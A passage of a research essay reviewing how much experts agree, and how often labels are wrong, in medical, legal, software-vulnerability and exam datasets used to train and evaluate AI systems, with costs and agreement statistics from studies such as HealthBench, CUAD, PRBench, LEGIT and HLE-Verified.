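Suicide may be harder to judge as well as more dangerous, for reasons that don't come from the stakes. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' judgements of suicide risk were only marginally better than chance, even for patients they could meet. Expert B pointed out that rating an answer also requires imagining who receives it, and that colleagues may imagine different people.

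### How HealthBench collects doctors' judgements

Three people are too few to settle much, but OpenAI has published a far larger set of physicians' judgements from HealthBench, the clinical benchmark mentioned earlier, to which 262 physicians contributed. Physicians wrote criteria for the conversations, with each criterion worth between −10 and +10 points, and a language model, GPT-4.1, determines which criteria an AI answer meets. *ClinConsensus* points out that HealthBench relies on this single automated grader, which OpenAI compared with physicians only afterwards.

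Physicians judged whether AI answers met 34 "consensus criteria", standard requirements that recur across many conversations. OpenAI labels the part of its benchmark that uses these criteria as validated by at least two physicians. Usually two physicians judged each answer against each criterion, and OpenAI released each physician's verdict separately.

HealthBench also has a "Hard" subset of 1,000 cases that most models still fail, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. A case can be hard for models without its answers being hard for a doctor to mark.

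In 2026, OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, which covers questions clinicians ask in their work. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review for medical staff, describes how 190 physicians in 50 countries cut 15,079 candidate examples down to 525 tasks. For each task, one physician created the conversation and wrote its criteria, another reviewed them independently, and a final round of adjudication resolved any remaining ambiguity. About a third of the tasks came from deliberate attempts to make the model fail. The review process should give a cleaner answer key than the original HealthBench's, although the final criteria don't show how much the reviewers initially disagreed.

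*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, checks the key's accuracy against clinical guidelines. Of 985 criteria with medical content, 881 had support in an authoritative guideline and 28 contradicted one. The guidelines did not cover another 67, and for 9 they noted a lack of consensus or evidence. A language model did most of the matching, with manual checks. Even allowing for its mistakes, criteria that contradict the guidelines seem rare, at around 3%, though the guidelines can also be wrong.

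OpenAI also had specialists write their own answers to the tasks, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. On questions about patient care, they scored 42.7 out of 100, compared with 51.0 for ChatGPT for Clinicians. Their lower score is only weak evidence that doctors reject each other's criteria, because a doctor can leave out a point when writing and still readily accept it when someone else raises it.

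### Where doctors split in HealthBench

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of the released verdicts, given by 186 physicians. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, where a case is one combination of conversation, answer and criterion. They passed answers 77% of the time, so two physicians guessing at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. Kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore a little under 0.4, which is low for people applying a written criterion.

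The benchmark groups its cases into seven clusters, and physicians' disagreement was between 19% and 30% in all of them. It was 25.8% for emergency referrals, which is 3.3 percentage points above the average. It was higher for context seeking (whether the AI asks for information it needs), at 30.0%, and lower for hedging (whether the answer expresses the right amount of doubt), at 19.2%. Disagreement also varied little by medical specialty. It was 24.1% in emergency medicine, 20.8% in family medicine and 25.0% in ophthalmology, and none of the 300 pairs of specialties differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

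Borgohain and Mariathas also break down the variation in the pass-or-fail labels. Differences between physicians account for 2.4% of it, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to the individual case, but not all of that remainder is disagreement. Their model has no term for the answer under review, so the remainder also includes variation between answers that both physicians judged the same way, agreeing that one met the criterion and another didn't. Judging by the overall disagreement rate, this variation makes up a bit under a third of the remainder. The rest is disagreement that neither a physician's general leniency nor the choice of criterion explains, and some of it may be plain inconsistency.

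The 2.4% is the more informative number because it means physicians' general leniency hardly mattered in HealthBench, whereas differences in strictness accounted for over half of the deviation among the three psychiatrists. The two studies differ in field and size, but also in what they ask of raters. HealthBench has raters judge whether an answer meets a stated criterion, yes or no, which leaves less room for a personal standard than a five-point scale for empathy does.

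### Missing information and real uncertainty

In a separate group process, physicians had recorded what kind of uncertainty was present in some of the prompts. Uncertainty was "reducible" if more information would help, for instance because the user left out relevant facts or phrased the question ambiguously, and "irreducible" if medicine has no clear answer.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Disagreement |
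|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Reducible uncertainty, the kind that more context could resolve, multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while irreducible uncertainty had no detectable effect. In a second set of prompts, physicians disagreed in 35.3% of cases where the context was insufficient and 25.8% where it was sufficient. My best guess is that when doctors know a question is open, they can agree that a good answer admits it, but when they lack a patient's age or history, they make different assumptions.

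This finding probably applies only to the hedging cases, since disagreement averages 19.2% across the three groups in the table, exactly the rate for the hedging cluster. If so, it concerns whether physicians agree that an AI expressed the right amount of doubt, and real medical uncertainty could still divide them over emergencies. The type of uncertainty also explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Still, the finding suggests an easy improvement, which is to give graders the patient's age, history and medication before they judge an answer. It may also apply to the psychiatrists, since Expert B's remark about imagining different recipients describes missing context well.

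Physicians also agreed about clearly good answers and disagreed more about middling ones. Borgohain and Mariathas found disagreement of 38.5% where the average pass rate was below half and 1.9% where it was above 94%. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because they computed the pass rate from the same verdicts. The pattern was weaker but still present when they left the case in question out of the calculation.

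### Urgent patients and breast biopsies

Two further sets of judgements cover cases ranging widely in how dangerous they are. In both, doctors judged patients or tissue rather than AI answers, but such judgements are often used as the answer key for an AI system.

In *AcuityBench*, Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 20 emergency physicians to judge from written descriptions of symptoms how urgently people needed care. Five physicians rated each of 667 cases, and the researchers set aside 217 as ambiguous because the physicians disagreed so much. The table groups cases by the panel's median rating and leaves out 211 whose median fell between two urgency levels.

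| Median verdict | Cases | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 85 | 36% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 132 | 23% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 119 | 48% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 120 | 20% |

Physicians disagreed least about the most urgent cases. The scale may partly explain this, because a median of "emergency" normally requires at least three of the five physicians to choose it, while opinions around a middle level can spread in both directions. But it doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since "monitor at home" is at the other end of the scale and 36% of its cases were ambiguous. The 120 emergencies in the table probably exclude many of the obvious ones, because the researchers had accepted 139 agreed emergencies from HealthBench without asking the panel again.

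Sorting cases by the median verdict hides some possible emergencies. If two physicians would send a patient to hospital at once and two would wait for weeks, the median may fall in the 24–48 hour group, where nearly half the cases were ambiguous. Doctors may therefore disagree often about patients who might be in danger, even if they agree well about those who plainly are.

A physician reviewed 20 of the most disputed cases and agreed with the panel's median in only 6, but rated GPT-5.4's descriptions of what each dispute was about highly. Linzmayer and colleagues take this to mean that physicians often see the same uncertainty and resolve it differently. This would happen if physicians had different thresholds for acting on the same risk.

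Pathologists showed a similar pattern in their own diagnoses. Between 2011 and 2014, 115 pathologists in eight US states each diagnosed 60 breast biopsies from single slides, and researchers compared their diagnoses with the consensus of three specialists. As Borgohain and Mariathas note, the pathologists matched the consensus 75.3% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for atypia, abnormal cells that raise the risk of cancer without being cancer. They matched it for 87% of benign samples, 84% of samples with abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, and 96% of invasive cancers. Agreement was therefore highest for invasive cancer, the most dangerous diagnosis, and lowest for atypia, which is in the middle of the range of severity.

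Difficulty, by contrast, had a clear effect. Pathologists matched the consensus on 81% of the slides they rated as easier and 62% of those they rated as harder.

Some pathologists also failed to reproduce their own diagnoses. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites research in which pathologists saw the same material again months later. They repeated their earlier diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers but only 53% of atypia. A doctor with a firm clinical philosophy should give the same diagnosis both times, so different philosophies can't explain much of the disagreement over atypia. None of the psychiatrists or HealthBench physicians graded the same answer twice, so it is hard to say how much of their disagreement comes from different philosophies and how much from inconsistency.

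### Do stakes matter on their own?

Doctors probably agree only slightly less about AI answers when the stakes are highest, if at all. The fairest comparison in the psychiatric study, between high and moderate severity, shows a gap of 0.055 on a five-point scale, and low severity doesn't fit the trend. In HealthBench, agreement on emergency referrals is slightly above average. Emergency physicians and pathologists agreed most about the clearest dangers. There is better evidence that borderline cases, missing information and vague standards cause disagreement, while an unusual specialty seems to add very little.

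These comparisons could still miss an effect of stakes, because dangerous cases are often clearer than harmless ones. A large haemorrhage is more dangerous than mild fatigue and easier to recognise. To separate stakes from clarity, researchers could take one borderline conversation and change only the consequence of a mistake, for example by making the untreated illness fatal in one version and unpleasant in the other. Several physicians would grade each version, and some would grade it twice.

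Even if physicians disagreed equally often about emergency and routine cases, their labels would be worse for safety in emergencies. If they split on a quarter of each, a model trained on their labels would learn about as much contested advice in both areas, but following contested advice in an emergency can kill someone.

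## What do lawyers' labels cost, and how far do lawyers agree?

Most contracts never reach a court, so two lawyers who disagree about whether a clause protects their client may never learn who was right. Legal labels therefore depend heavily on lawyers' time and on agreement among them. In medicine, by contrast, a biopsy or a patient's recovery eventually settles some disputes.

### The price of 13,000 labels

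The best-known cost figure comes from the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (CUAD) (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), a collection of 510 commercial contracts with the important clauses marked. It covers 41 kinds of clause, such as the governing law or a promise not to disparage the other party. Law students trained for 70 to 100 hours, then marked 13,101 clauses using more than 100 pages of instructions. Three more annotators verified each label, and experienced lawyers checked the quality.

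Hendrycks and colleagues value this work at over $2 million. They assume that people reviewed each of 9,283 pages at least four times, that each review took 5 to 10 minutes, and that an hour of review cost $500.

| Time per page | Total hours | Cost at $500 an hour | Cost per labelled clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3,094 | $1.5 million | $118 |
| 10 minutes | 6,189 | $3.1 million | $236 |

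At $2 million, the work comes to about six and a half minutes a page and $153 a label. Hendrycks and colleagues call their estimate conservative, although the low end of their assumptions gives only $1.5 million. Pipitone and Houir Alami (2024), in *LegalBench-RAG*, also say that replicating CUAD would cost around $2 million, but they reuse the same assumptions, so their figure isn't independent.

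Nobody paid that much, because students did the labelling and the $500 is what large American law firms charge clients for an hour of a lawyer's time. At $35 an hour, the most that a later project paid its students, the same hours would cost $108,000 to $217,000, or $8 to $17 a label. A real replication would cost more because it would need some experienced lawyers, but the comparison shows how much the famous figure depends on the hourly rate. Dividing the total by the number of marked clauses also ignores the annotators' work in finding which clauses a contract lacks. Counting one answer for each of the 41 clause types in each of the 510 contracts gives 20,910 answers, at about $96 each if the total is $2 million.

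CUAD also covers the easier part of a contract lawyer's work, which is finding clauses. It has no labels for advising a client about the risk a clause creates. Hendrycks and colleagues treat that advice as a separate task, which depends on the client's business and tolerance for risk and usually falls to senior lawyers.

### Unpaid attorneys and a panel

The dataset *ACORD* (Wang, Zubkov and colleagues, 2025) moves a step towards the harder work. Lawyers seldom draft a contract from scratch; they look for a good existing clause and adapt it. The researchers therefore had people rate, from 1 to 5 stars, how well clauses answered 114 requests, such as "mutual liability cap". Two experienced attorneys and one student rated each clause. The 12 attorneys were unpaid, and the 10 students earned $20 to $35 an hour.

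Wang and colleagues put the value of the labelling at over $1 million, counting attorneys at $550 an hour and everyone else at $150. That comes to at least $286 for each of the 3,491 pairs of a request and a clause that were rated individually. The dataset's other 123,168 pairs all have one star. The researchers made them by matching requests with clauses from unrelated categories, mostly clauses that CUAD's annotators had already sorted. Researchers can therefore use old expert labels to produce obvious mismatches at almost no cost, but they need new ratings to distinguish a good liability cap from an excellent one.

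In 21% of ratings, the three annotators were more than two stars apart or disagreed about whether the clause was relevant at all. A panel of three to six experienced attorneys then adjusted the scores until they were within two stars of each other, and the final label is the average. Scores of 3, 5 and 5 are within this limit and would be averaged to 4.33. Under the rubric, 3 means that the clause has a defect, such as being unfairly one-sided, and 5 means that it is exemplary, so an average of 4.33 can hide a dispute about whether to use the clause. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in lawyers' experience and industry, among other things.

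People and software also had difficulty with different requests. Annotators found "as-is" clauses (the buyer takes the goods with all their faults) easier to pick out than broad indemnities, in which one party promises to cover a wide range of the other's losses. One search system had a perfect ranking score on the broad indemnities but a zero on the as-is clauses.

### Does this system comply with the law?

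The European Union's AI Act puts special duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. For *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, some with deliberate violations. Six people with legal training rated the excerpts, with three people assigned to each one. They rated the probability that the system complied with one article of the Act, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Few specialists in the Act were willing and able to do long annotation work, so the researchers also accepted law students and graduates.

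Krippendorff's alpha was 0.651, a little below the 0.67 that researchers commonly ask for. The experts differed most over Article 10, on the data used to build a system, and Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The average standard deviation of the three scores was 0.638 for Article 10 and 0.612 for Article 15. Scores of 3, 4 and 4 have a standard deviation of 0.47, while 3, 4 and 5 have 0.82. The largest single disagreement was over a credit-scoring system and Article 9, on risk management, where the scores were 1, 5 and 5.

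As with the three psychiatrists, much of the disagreement came from differences in strictness. One annotator scored well below the others and another well above, and alpha rises to 0.786 without those two. Marino and colleagues were right to keep them in, because removing outliers after seeing the scores nearly always improves agreement.

The study has little evidence on difficulty or stakes. Annotators could mark an excerpt as difficult to score, but few ever did. Every system was high-risk under the Act, so there is no low-stakes group for comparison.

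### Agreeing on the criteria but not on the grades

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on open-ended professional questions. For the benchmark, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks, 500 in law and 600 in finance, with 19,356 criteria for grading the answers. One expert wrote each task and its grading criteria, and a second reviewed and edited them. Experts who had not written the task then checked each criterion and marked 93.9% as valid.

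That figure measures whether experts think a criterion is fair. To find out whether they would apply it in the same way, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts grade answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks. Cohen's kappa was 0.589 with all the grades pooled. Experts can agree that a criterion is fair and still apply it differently. For example, two lawyers could both approve of penalising an answer for discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code, but disagree about whether a passing mention counts as discussing it. The instructions were to write criteria so objective that most readers would grade them alike, so lawyers would probably agree less on vaguer ones.

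PRBench's "Hard" subset, like HealthBench's, consists of the tasks on which AI models did worst, and Akyürek and colleagues don't report a separate kappa for it. Experts also tagged each task with the kind of economic consequence involved, from avoiding penalties to none at all. Comparing agreement across those tags would be a crude test of whether agreement varies with the stakes, but the paper doesn't report kappa by tag either.

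### Korean lawyers on easy, medium and hard cases

The LEGIT study, *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025), looks more promising because its researchers sorted the cases by difficulty before lawyers graded anything. They started from 24,406 Korean district court judgments. A language model turned each judgment into a tree, with the plaintiff's claim at the top, the smaller issues it depended on below, and the court's conclusion on each. An AI system then received the facts and had to predict and justify the outcome.

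Seven licensed Korean lawyers, split into two groups that could not confer, graded AI answers to 44 of these problems (15 easy, 15 medium and 14 hard). For each issue, they recorded whether the AI had raised it and whether it had reached the court's conclusion. Agreement between the groups (alpha) was 0.87, far higher than in AIReg-Bench.

Lee and colleagues break down the AI systems' scores by difficulty, but not the lawyers' agreement. The scores fell as cases got harder. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) similarly found that AI systems made more mistakes on questions about the AI Act that an annotator considered harder. Both results concern how well AI systems produce answers, not how well anyone judges them.

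Even a breakdown would need careful reading, because "hard" in LEGIT means that a case has many issues. A case with fifteen simple issues counts as hard, though a lawyer may need only a moment to check each one. The 0.87 is also for total scores out of 10, and half of those points depend on whether the AI predicted the court's final order. In a case with seven smaller issues, a dispute about one of them changes the score by at most 0.7 points, while a dispute about the final order changes it by 5. Two groups that agree on the final order will therefore give fairly similar totals even if they disagree on some of the smaller issues.

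The lawyers worked 12.78 hours in total at about $187 an hour, so the labels cost roughly $2,400. The 44 problems contained 300 issues and each group graded all of them, so one lawyer's verdict on one issue took about 77 seconds and cost $4. The labels were this cheap because a judge had already done the legal work, and the lawyers only had to compare an answer with the judge's conclusions.

### How lawyers reach near-perfect agreement

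Agreement is highest on questions whose answers are written in the document. For *From Judgments to Issues*, which tests AI summaries of Italian tax judgments, two experts with doctorates in tax law independently listed the legal issues in the same 20 judgments. One found 47 and the other 37, and all 37 were on the longer list. That is an overlap of 88% by the usual measure, F1, which is twice the number of shared items divided by the combined length of the two lists. For the laws and precedents the judge had used to resolve each issue, F1 was 97%. The citations are printed in the judgment, so the experts only had to decide which ones mattered. They had also practised on 20 other judgments and written joint guidelines on what counts as an issue.

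Lawyers seem to agree more when the question is narrower, even if the material stays the same. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), legal experts rated the correctness of AI answers, first as a whole on a five-point scale and then piece by piece, with the pieces fixed in advance. Agreement improved by 11% in the piece-by-piece ratings. Agreement can be low when the question is broad. Annotators for *JUDGEBERT* (2025) judged how well a simplified text kept its legal meaning, and they agreed only 26% of the time, with an alpha of 0.10. A comparison of rubrics with pairwise judgements by 51 lawyers also examines the form of the question.

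Other high agreement figures are examples of the kappa paradox. The two Italian experts also rated the AI's summaries and gave nearly all of them a 4 or a 5. Gwet's AC2, a relative of AC1, was at least 0.93 for every quality they rated, but kappa was close to zero for several. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators agreed 97% of the time on whether an AI had carried out a given step of legal reasoning, but kappa was 0.14. Because there were so few low scores, neither result shows that the raters would recognise bad work.

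The choice of measure can also make agreement look higher. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that at least two of three legally trained annotators chose the same label for 96% of queries. Random guessing among three labels would produce that result 78% of the time, and with only two labels, at least two annotators would always agree. Alpha for the same annotations was 0.615.

### Why a court's decision is a poor label

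A court's verdict is a reasonable ground truth for what the court ordered, but a much worse measure of how good a piece of legal work was. This limits how well verdicts can replace lawyers' labels, even though courts produce them in huge numbers at no cost to AI developers.

Lee and colleagues give the example of an insurance claim that the court dismissed. Two AI answers predict the dismissal, but only one addresses whether the death was an accident under the policy. A lawyer would find that answer more useful, but both get the same score when labels are based on the outcome.

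Good advice can also precede a bad result. Suppose a lawyer tells many clients that they have a 70% chance of winning, and is right about the odds. About three in ten will still lose, and labels based on outcomes would mark the advice to those clients as wrong. The result depends partly on the evidence and on how well the other side argues.

In many cases the law leaves part of the decision to the judge. Korean criminal law may allow any sentence between, say, six months and two years, so a prediction of one year isn't a legal error if the judge chose 18 months. Lee and colleagues therefore left out criminal cases and civil cases involving damages or shares of blame.

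Their rubrics record the court's reasoning as well as its order, which solves part of the problem. But when Lee and colleagues used the scores as rewards to train a small open model, it raised fewer of the relevant issues, even though it became better at predicting final orders. A client would usually want to hear about subtle issues, but Lee and colleagues suggest that the model learned to keep to straightforward ones because a mistake on a subtle issue can spoil the final answer.

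### A trend with difficulty?

None of these studies measures whether lawyers agree less as legal questions get harder. The nearest thing to evidence comes from the Italian study, where the second expert found 79% of all the issues the first had found, but an average of 91% per judgment. The missed issues were therefore concentrated in judgments with many issues, as one would expect if experts disagree more on complicated cases. The second expert missed only ten issues, though, and the argument is partly circular, because a judgment counts as complicated if one expert lists many extra issues in it.

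The legal data show that lawyers' labels are expensive and that lawyers agree moderately. When lawyers had to apply a standard to unfamiliar text, as in AIReg-Bench and PRBench, chance-corrected agreement was around 0.6. Where agreement was higher or lower, the difference seems to depend on how narrow the question was, and nothing suggests that it depends on how much was at stake.

The hardest legal judgements may be missing from the data. CUAD leaves out advice about risk, and LEGIT leaves out decisions at the judge's discretion. Pipitone and Houir Alami dropped whole categories of clause because the annotations were inconsistent. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), which kept three categories with low agreement, notes that many legal datasets have only one annotator per item or report no agreement at all. If researchers tend to remove the questions on which lawyers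 disagree, the hardest questions will have few labels, and agreement on the remaining labels will overstate how far lawyers agree.

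## How often do security labels and exam answer keys prove wrong when checked?

In software security and in exams with answer keys, researchers can count wrong labels instead of only measuring how far labellers agree. Programmers can often run the code to see who was right, whereas lawyers who disagree seldom find out.

### How a patch becomes a label

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use. To train a detector, a program that flags such flaws, researchers need many functions (the small named blocks that make up a program) labelled "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable". Expert review is slow, and *DiverseVul* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2023) puts the manual work behind one earlier dataset, Devign, at around 600 hours.

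As a shortcut, most large datasets of vulnerable code infer their labels from past repairs. Chen and colleagues collected 7,514 commits (saved changes to a program) that repaired security flaws. They labelled the old version of each changed function vulnerable and the new version safe, which gave them 18,945 vulnerable functions.

A repair often changes code that was not vulnerable. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes a repair to the compression library zstd that changed four functions. The programmers added a missing check on the remaining output space to one function, and only lines that print debugging messages to the other three. The dataset BigVul labels all four as vulnerable, so three of the four labels are wrong, and a detector that correctly classifies those three functions as not vulnerable loses marks.

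### Checking the labels by hand

In *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023) compared 70 functions labelled vulnerable from each of four datasets with the reports or warnings behind the labels. They judged 20% of the labels wrong in Devign, 46% in BigVul and 71% in D2A, which takes its labels from the warnings of an automatic code checker. They found no errors in Juliet, whose makers planted the flaws themselves.

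In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) spent more than 150 hours reviewing 300 functions labelled vulnerable, 100 from each of three datasets. Only 39 of the BigVul functions, 47 of the Devign functions and 65 of the DiverseVul functions were vulnerable. In Devign, 54% of the wrong labels came from commits that hadn't repaired a security flaw. In DiverseVul, 66% came from functions that programmers had changed only to accommodate the repair, for example to pass along the size of a buffer.

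Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, tried to keep the shortcut but remove most of its errors. In their dataset, PrimeVul, they labelled a function vulnerable if it was the only one a repair had changed, or if an expert's public description of the flaw pointed to it. In samples of 50, they judged 86% of the labels from the first rule correct and 92% of those from the second. They judged only 24% of Devign's labels correct.

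| Labels judged correct | Croft and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Ding and colleagues | Risse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 54% | 25% | – | 39% |
| Devign | 80% | – | 24% | 47% |
| DiverseVul | – | 60% | – | 65% |

Devign's labels were 80% correct in one check and 24% correct in another, mainly because the teams meant different things by "vulnerable". Croft and colleagues accepted a label if the changed code was relevant to the reported flaw, and they gave ambiguous cases the benefit of the doubt. Risse and colleagues accepted a label only if the function itself contained the flaw, not if it merely called a function that did. Ding and colleagues also rejected labels where the flaw was spread over several functions. The samples were small, but not small enough to explain the gap. Chance may matter more for BigVul's 25%, which seems to rest on just 32 functions.

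Croft and colleagues checked only functions labelled vulnerable. Risse and colleagues mistakenly say that they also checked functions labelled safe, and suggest this as another reason for the gap.

Security labels are wrong partly because they classify single functions, and whether a function is vulnerable can depend on the rest of the program. Risse and colleagues found 151 real vulnerabilities, and recognising any of them required information from outside the function. For example, a function that divides by a number it receives is dangerous only if some other part of the program can send it a zero. The doctors also disagreed more when they lacked a patient's history, but here the dataset leaves out the context for everyone who uses it. Even when they could see the whole repair, Risse and colleagues' two reviewers initially agreed on only 82% of functions, with a kappa of 0.64.

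None of these audits covers the functions labelled as safe, because no test can prove that a function has no flaw. The error rates above therefore leave out vulnerable functions that were wrongly labelled as safe. Croft and colleagues cite their earlier finding that one dataset contained at least twice as many hidden vulnerabilities as known ones.

### Checking the labels by running the code

Zhang and Chen checked every function labelled vulnerable in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul, 35,849 in all, rather than a sample. They used an AI agent, Claude Opus 5, which took about 20 minutes per function and cost about $60,000 in total, or $1.67 per label. People would have taken about 18,000 hours at the half-hour per function that Risse and colleagues needed.

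For each function, the agent rebuilt the program as it was before and after the repair. It then wrote a test meant to expose the suspected flaw, ran it on both versions and traced any failure to its cause. Zhang and Chen count a label as confirmed if the test reveals a real defect caused by the function.

A test that finds nothing isn't enough to overturn a label, because the test may have been bad. To correct a label, the agent had to pass seven checks, which included showing that the disputed code had run and that the test could have detected the flaw. It also had to explain from the source code why the function did not have the flaw. Cases that met neither standard stayed undecided.

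| | BigVul | PrimeVul | DiverseVul | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions labelled vulnerable | 10,900 | 6,004 | 18,945 | 35,849 |
| Confirmed | 40.5% | 92.2% | 55.7% | 57.2% |
| Corrected to "not vulnerable" | 43.4% | 1.5% | 10.6% | 19.0% |
| Tested but undecided | 13.6% | 6.2% | 32.3% | 22.3% |
| No usable test | 2.6% | 0.1% | 1.4% | 1.5% |

PrimeVul's 92.2% fits well with Ding and colleagues' own estimates, which suggests their stricter rules work. Across all three datasets, at least 19% of the labels are wrong by Zhang and Chen's standard, and the figure would rise to 43% if every unresolved label were also wrong.

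Two authors with experience in the field then reviewed 581 of the agent's decisions without seeing its verdicts. Depending on the dataset, they supported 90% to 92% of the confirmations and 93% to 99% of the corrections. They contradicted 12 decisions and found too little evidence for another 24. They had helped write the criteria, so their review is better evidence that the agent applied the criteria properly than that the criteria are right.

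Earlier audits provide a more independent check on the agent. On 92 BigVul functions, it agreed with Risse and colleagues 77% of the time (kappa 0.55). Risse and colleagues agreed with Croft and colleagues at the same kappa on the 70 functions that both teams had checked. In 17 of the agent's 21 disagreements with Risse and colleagues, it judged a function vulnerable that they considered safe. Definitions also matter here, because Zhang and Chen accept any real defect in the function, even one that the repair wasn't meant to fix.

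### Are the undecided cases the hard ones?

Undecided labels are probably more common in harder cases, if "hard" means that it is difficult to tell which function is responsible for a flaw. Zhang and Chen break down the undecided cases by dataset and not by difficulty, but the datasets differ in how clearly they locate the flaw. PrimeVul favours repairs that changed a single function, which leaves little doubt about where the flaw was, and only 6% of its labels stayed undecided. In DiverseVul, where one repair can label many functions, 32% did.

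But these cases are hard for an agent to settle by experiment, and a person might find some of them easy. The rules also make a wrong label more likely than a right one to stay undecided, because one successful test confirms a label, whereas a correction has to pass all seven checks.

There is a hint of this in the 100 DiverseVul functions that Risse and colleagues had reviewed. The agent confirmed the labels of 59, corrected 28 and left 13 undecided. In DiverseVul as a whole, it confirmed about the same share (56%) but corrected only 11%, leaving about a third undecided. Nearly all of the extra decisions in the sample were therefore corrections. Zhang and Chen took the sample's decisions from a different record of the runs, which may account for some of the difference, so I would not put much weight on the exact figures. Still, DiverseVul's true error rate is probably well above 11%.

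Zhang and Chen leave all the unresolved cases out of their corrected datasets, which is sensible because guesses would add new errors. But models trained on the cleaned data then learn mostly from vulnerabilities that are easy to demonstrate. The legal datasets similarly lost the clauses that annotators labeled inconsistently.

### What wrong labels do to a detector

Zhang and Chen rescored five detectors, all trained on the original labels, against the corrected ones. On both BigVul and DiverseVul, every detector's F1 fell. F1 combines the share of a detector's alarms that are right with the share of vulnerable functions it catches. For one detector, LineVul, the share of BigVul alarms counted as right fell from 91% under the original labels to 47% on the corrected test set.

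Training on corrected labels raised F1 for four of the five detectors on each dataset. When Zhang and Chen removed the relabelled functions from the test, all four gains remained on DiverseVul, but three of the four on BigVul became losses. Those three detectors seem to have learned not to flag harmless functions that a repair happens to change, without getting better at recognising real vulnerabilities. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

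A detector can do well on the original labels without understanding code. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the word counts of each function, and it scored comparably to the best published detectors.

Pooling datasets doesn't solve the problem either. Zhang and Chen found 25,807 distinct functions labelled vulnerable in at least one of the three datasets, and 2,707 of these also appear with the label "not vulnerable".

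### How severe is a vulnerability?

Security specialists measure stakes with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. The score depends on several separate judgements, such as how complex an attack would be, whether it requires a user to do something, and how much damage it could cause.

*The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) compares the scores of 288 organisations that register vulnerabilities with those in the US National Vulnerability Database. For most of the vulnerabilities they scored, 73% of the organisations differed from the database on at least one judgement. The figure was 48% by another measure, which takes the viewpoint of people who use the scores. Software vendors and emergency response teams often gave higher scores, while independent researchers tended to give lower ones.

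Two of the most common causes of disagreement were descriptions with too little detail and scorers having different information. The disagreement has eased since 2025, possibly because descriptions have become more detailed. As with HealthBench, providing better information looks like a cheaper remedy than adding experts.

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) reports that specialists disagree on ratings for minor weaknesses, such as a missing protective setting on a web cookie, as well as for common, serious types of vulnerability. Some participants questioned whether CVSS suits the minor weaknesses at all.

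Doubtful severity scores make it harder to find out whether stakes affect supervision. If researchers compared label errors in high-severity and low-severity vulnerabilities, and many of the scores were doubtful, the two groups would overlap and a real difference between them would look smaller than it is.

Severity also decides which vulnerabilities get expert attention. Zhang and Chen report that in April 2026 the agency behind the US database announced that it would give priority to riskier vulnerabilities, after submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Higher stakes attract more supervision here, but someone has to estimate the risk before the experts look closely.

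### Wrong answers in a very hard exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 2,500 questions from subject experts to test the strongest AI models. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, compared the chemistry and biology answers with published research and judged about 29% of them wrong or misleading. The exam's makers then ran their own check and arrived at 18%.

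*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough revision. Outside specialists checked each question, its answer and its worked solution, several AI models attempted the question eight times, and a second group of experts decided the result. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 unresolved.

Many of the revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect anyone's score, so the 73% figure overstates how much of the answer key was wrong. The published results allow a better estimate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38 percentage points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed, and by just under 10 points on the whole exam. If the rise came only from the changed questions, they make up about 26% of the exam. The same calculation gives almost exactly the same figure for most of the other models tested.

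Some of these corrections only repair notation, but many answers were plainly wrong. One question asks how often a model should accept a draft written by an identical model when using a particular method for speeding up text generation. The answer in the key was less than 100% of the time, because hardware causes tiny rounding differences. But the question was about the theoretical rate, which is exactly 100%.

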